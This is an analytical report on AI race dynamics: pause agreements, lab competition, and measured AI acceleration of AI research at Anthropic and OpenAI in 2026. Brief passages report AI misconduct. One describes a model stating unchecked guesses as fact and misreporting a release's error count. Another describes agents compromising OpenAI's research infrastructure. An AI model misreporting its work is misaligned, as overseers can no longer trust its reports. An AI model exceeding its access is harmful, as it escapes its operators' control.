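In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the development of new capabilities so that safety research can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents and their profits.

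How a slowdown affects leaders and followers depends on who slows down. The figures in the table come from Gan's country model and from the simple example above, with a follower six months behind.

| Who slows down | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|
| The leader stops alone | The follower draws level after 12 months |
| The leader halves its speed | It is never overtaken, but its lead shrinks from 6 units to 2.2 and its catch-up time from 12 months to about 7 |
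| The leader slows below the speed of the follower's own research | The follower eventually overtakes |
| Both stop | The gap stays the same, but the catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two |

The last row explains the title of Gan's paper. Even if both sides obey an agreement to stop, their stocks of chips keep growing. A follower that secretly restarted after two years could use far more compute than at the start and would catch up with the frozen leader sooner. The leader would have less time to notice and respond, so the agreement needs more monitoring as it ages. After about 19 months in Gan's main example, monitoring costs more than the two sides are willing to pay. Halving its cost extends that to almost 32 months. These dates rest on invented national payoffs, so only the direction of the effects is informative.

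Agreements become harder as followers catch up. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. In Gan's main example, no agreement between such rivals would hold, though one could start if monitoring cost half as much. Each Chinese lab that moves closer to the frontier shortens the time in which American labs could safely stop.

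One lab's restraint also achieves little among companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing labs during a future period in which AI progresses from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists. In the model, this period lasts 18 months if the labs race and 69 months if they all follow a common limit on compute for capability research, chosen to serve their joint interest. If only one lab follows the limit, its rivals slow down only partly. Gan starts from a severe assumption of a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, but competition for first place still accounts for much of the racing when he lowers the figure to 25%.

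The voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 commits six companies to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from going faster.

Gan also considers labs that publish every new capability finding immediately. No lab could then get ahead, so each would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real open-weight releases don't go that far, because developers publish them late and keep some of their research private. A company that is ahead is unlikely to choose complete openness, because it would lose its main commercial reward for discovering things first.

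Which labs an agreement covers matters as much to a late entrant as how fast it lets them advance. A rule that bound only the most capable labs would let the others keep advancing until they reached its limit, which is the easiest way back to the frontier in any of these models. But a rule that stopped every lab at its current level would preserve the leaders' advantage for as long as it lasted.

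## AI that does AI research: whether it shuts out late entrants

In RAND's simulations, the largest gaps came mostly from runs in which better AI sped up AI research. During 2026 the labs and outside evaluators began to measure how strong that effect is. A late entrant has reason to worry about a loop that it can't fully join:

1. A lab trains a model that is better than anything on sale.
2. Its researchers immediately use the model to write code, run experiments and find faults in training runs.
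3. Research goes faster, so the next model arrives sooner or improves by more.
4. Rivals get the first model months later, get a restricted version or never get it, so their research speeds up by less.
5. The lab's next model is even further ahead of what rivals can use, and the loop starts again.

In the extreme case, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and trains its own successor without people. AI that does research can widen the leader's lead long before that point, if it speeds up the leader's research more than the follower's by enough to outweigh what the follower learns by copying.

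### A worked example

Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader, where a month means the progress a lab would make in a month without AI help. If AI speeds up the leader's research by a factor of 1.5 and the follower's by a factor of 1.3, then in a year the leader makes 12 × 1.5 = 18 months of progress and the follower makes 12 × 1.3 = 15.6. The gap grows to 6 + 18 − 15.6 = 8.4 months.

The follower's lag in calendar months is shorter than the gap in months of unaided work, because AI speeds up the follower too. At 1.3 times the unaided speed, the follower needs 6 ÷ 1.3 = 4.6 months to reach the leader's starting level. A year later, it needs 8.4 ÷ 1.3 = 6.5 months to reach the leader's new level.

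| Leader's speed | Follower's speed | Gap after a year (months of unaided work) | Calendar lag at the start | Calendar lag after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 4.0 months | 4.0 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 8.4 | 4.6 months | 6.5 months |
| 1.8 | 1.3 | 12.0 | 4.6 months | 9.2 months |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 12.0 | 6.0 months | 12.0 months |

If AI speeds up both labs equally, the follower trails by less time than it would without AI. The harm to the follower comes from AI speeding up the leader more.

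The example leaves out copying. In Li Gan's equation from the previous section, the follower closes about 13% of the gap each month by learning from the leader. If the gap had been steady at six months of work and the leader then did an extra 0.2 months of work per month, the gap would widen by 0.2 ÷ 0.133 = 1.5 months and settle at 7.5 months. The gap grows without limit only if the leader's advantage in research speed also keeps growing. Secrecy could widen the gap more than the speed-up itself. If the leader also kept enough of its work secret to halve the follower's rate of learning, the gap would settle at 15 months.

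### Code written and research done

The most quoted figures measure code output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

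Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, worked out what eight times as much code could mean for research. Kwa assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model, output then rises by

8^0.5 = 2.83 times,

where the exponent is the share of time spent on coding. The gain is much smaller than eightfold because extra code is worth less when a researcher has no more time for thinking, reading results and talking to colleagues.

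The estimate falls further if the new code is worth less than the old. In an earlier METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines to complete a task. Correcting for the extra lines, and assuming that AI helps less with high-stakes code, lowers the estimate to about 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa's central estimate is around 2.5, and other METR staff disagree with it.

A lab's progress also depends on compute. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research:

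research speed = (researchers' speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45.

If researchers become 2.83 times as productive but compute stays the same, research goes only 1.77 times as fast. With the lower range, it goes 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. Researchers would have to become 3.5 times as productive for research to go twice as fast.

| Measure at Anthropic | Figure |
|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote, May 2026 | over 80% |
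| Code merged per engineer, compared with 2024 | 8 times |
| Staff's own estimate of their output, March 2026 (median of 130) | 4 times |
| Kwa's estimate of a researcher's output | about 2.5 times |
| Speed of research as a whole, by Greenblatt's formula | about 1.4 to 1.8 times |

People's estimates of their own gains from AI are weak evidence. In METR's trial from early 2025, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and noted that surveys have generally produced larger estimates than field experiments.

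Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points to an inconsistency in Anthropic's account. Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold productivity gain, but the company also estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a gain about ten times larger, or roughly fortyfold. By Greenblatt's formula, a fortyfold gain would make research 7.6 times as fast. Either the staff's estimates were far too high, or Anthropic was underestimating how much its research had sped up.

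### What METR found inside Anthropic

The best measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. It had access to data on training and compute, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

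METR relied partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. If speed doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. That matches the upper end of the estimates from code, which are based on different evidence, but the match could be chance because the ranges are so wide.

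The index mostly covers tasks that a computer can check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Epoch AI also saw acceleration in public data, on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where labs can easily run reinforcement learning.

Evidence from outside the labs is weaker still. In August, METR (2026) examined the public record of improvements to algorithms and found no appreciable acceleration, which its researchers called "somewhat of a puzzle". Labs now rarely publish their best efficiency gains, so that record could miss much of what AI has contributed.

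Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If McCandlish is right, part of the advantage is knowing how to organise research around AI, which a follower who buys the same model would still have to work out.

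Anthropic's public estimates of how much AI was speeding up its research rose during the year. In June, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 put the acceleration "well short" of a doubling. In August, its public report said only that the speedup had not yet reached a factor of two. The private version of the report was less certain, with a central estimate just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public figures were not false, but a rival relying on them would have underestimated Anthropic's pace.

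### Assistants more than researchers

Anthropic's staff told METR that they mainly use AI as an assistant and that it makes few fully autonomous contributions. In a sample of 886 internal uses of a nearly final Mythos 5, Anthropic found 41 in which the model stated an unchecked guess as fact. In one, it reported that a software release was healthy after checking for only one kind of error. It later undercounted the errors by a factor of 20.

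AI does much better when a person has defined the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents an open AI safety problem, in which a weak model has to supervise a stronger one. The agents recovered 97% of the possible improvement, while two human researchers recovered 23% in a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

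AI's judgement about what to try next is improving more slowly. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had chosen a poor direction and asked models for a better one. A separate model, which could see how the session ended, rated the AI's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the AI's suggestion higher only about 20% of the time.

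OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, describes a similar division of labour. It reports that in mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours in total than people. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output. In the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI did not estimate how much its research had sped up overall.

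### Models that outsiders could not use

The feedback loop of using AI to build better AI depends on how long a lab has a model to itself. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for three and a half months before the public could use a model of that class. Second Thoughts argued in the spring that early access to the best coding agents was becoming an important advantage.

Anthropic continued the practice with its next models. It finished training three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2 (July), Model 3 (August to September) and Model 4 (September to October). According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, is a variant of Model 3, and Anthropic was already using Model 4. The public therefore got Model 3's capabilities about six weeks to a little over three months after its training ended, and was still one model behind Anthropic.

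These unreleased models also change the measured trend. Mowshowitz acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone can be read as showing a steady pace with one jump at Mythos Preview. Adding the internal models raised Anthropic's estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

A delay in access sets the follower back more when the tools are improving quickly. If each year of progress adds 0.5 to the speed-up that AI provides, a follower whose tools are five months old has a speed-up about 0.2 lower than the leader's, which is the difference between 1.5 and 1.3 in the worked example. With a three-month delay, the difference is 0.125.

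Releasing a model does not necessarily give rivals full use of it. Claude Fable 5 came with classifiers that detect work on building frontier models, such as pretraining pipelines, software for training across many chips, and chip design. Anthropic's apps sent these requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, while in its API they failed unless the developer had set up a fallback. Anthropic said it did not want to speed up developers who might lack comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, so the classifiers also protect its business.

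However, a follower does not need the leader's own model, because it can use the best model that any lab sells. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April, while Mythos Preview was still restricted, and in June GPT-5.5 Pro was only a point behind Claude Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index. Competition between two leaders therefore kept the public tools close to the private ones, at least on average. A follower would lose that protection if one lab pulled clearly ahead or if the leaders all withheld their best models.

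### What limits the leader's advantage

Followers already use public models for this kind of work, as Google DeepMind's engineers did with Claude. But heavy use is expensive. In August the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000, so the average was at least $940. A lab with 200 researchers who used as much would pay at least $47 million over 250 working days, a third of what MiniMax spent on R&D compute in a year. OpenAI runs its own models, so it pays only the cost of serving them.

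Experiments still need compute, which slows the feedback loop at every lab. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling researchers' productivity makes research only about 1.5 times as fast if compute stays the same. But by the same formula, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good staff and tools does research at only 35% of the leader's speed (0.1^0.45). To keep up, its researchers would have to be 6.6 times as productive as the leader's. Meta, with a little over half of OpenAI's compute, would reach about 78% of OpenAI's speed. Epoch AI adds that a lab with more compute can also run more copies of its best model on its own research.

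The returns from automating AI research may also diminish. Dean Ball's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in the policy writer's Hyperdimensional, starts from Dario Amodei's estimate that a lab's human researchers make its training about four times as efficient each year. Automated researchers might raise that to 40 times if there are many easy improvements, or only to 4.8 times if people have already been finding most of them. In the least favourable case, AI finds the same improvements sooner and then runs out. Followers would eventually find them too, and the leader's advantage would shrink.

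AI does not speed up all the slow parts of an organisation. At Anthropic, Claude wrote code faster than people could review it, and staff produced more ideas than the company could pursue. Safety work can also slow the leader. In July, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In August it further restricted its Astra models, and the following week the chips assigned to them fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so OpenAI lost time on its best models but little research overall.

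Meta returned to the frontier in October 2026, in the same months that METR measured a doubled pace at Anthropic. This is the strongest evidence that automated research had not shut out rich followers by that autumn. Meta's drop in November coincided with a change of index, so it is weak evidence that automated research had reopened the gap.

### Forecasts

Independent researchers underestimated how much AI would speed up research in 2026. Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times, according to Mowshowitz. In *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, Greenblatt estimated that AI had made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. The effect on research as a whole would have been smaller, since engineering is only part of it. In April, Epoch AI called the gains "maybe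 noticeable but not game-changing" and expected that to change within a few years.

The labs expect much more. In May, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said there was a more than 60% chance that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. It aims to have an automated researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

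Mowshowitz wrote after METR's assessment in November that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That is a long extrapolation from about one year of data. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and was not confident.

Full automation of AI research would affect late entrants differently depending on how much compute they have. Anthropic expects that the pace of progress would then depend entirely on compute and on how fast AI finds more efficient methods. A lab with a lot of compute and a model good enough to do research would no longer need to match the leaders' staff, which could help Meta or SpaceXAI. A lab with little compute would be worse off than today because it could no longer make up for its lack of chips with skilled researchers.

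### Evidence that would show the effect

The better sign that AI research by AI is shutting out late entrants would be a lag in months that grows over several generations, measured the same way each time. The Chinese labs' lag had not grown in this way by late November. A growing gap in index points would not be enough. If the frontier moved twice as fast and a follower stayed seven months behind, the gap in points would double even though the follower had lost no time.

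Even a longer lag could have other causes, such as tighter export controls. Automated research would be a more likely cause if the lag grew among labs whose shares of compute had barely changed, and if leaders kept their models in-house for longer. Fewer human interventions in long research tasks would also be evidence, since a lab can speed up only so much if its people still have to steer every project.

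The most direct test is to measure research speed at a leader and a follower with the same method. If METR found that Meta or Moonshot had also nearly doubled its pace, the labs would be speeding up at about the same rate. If the follower's pace had risen by only 20% or 30%, the leader would be pulling ahead much faster than in the worked example. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so there is no matching figure for a follower.
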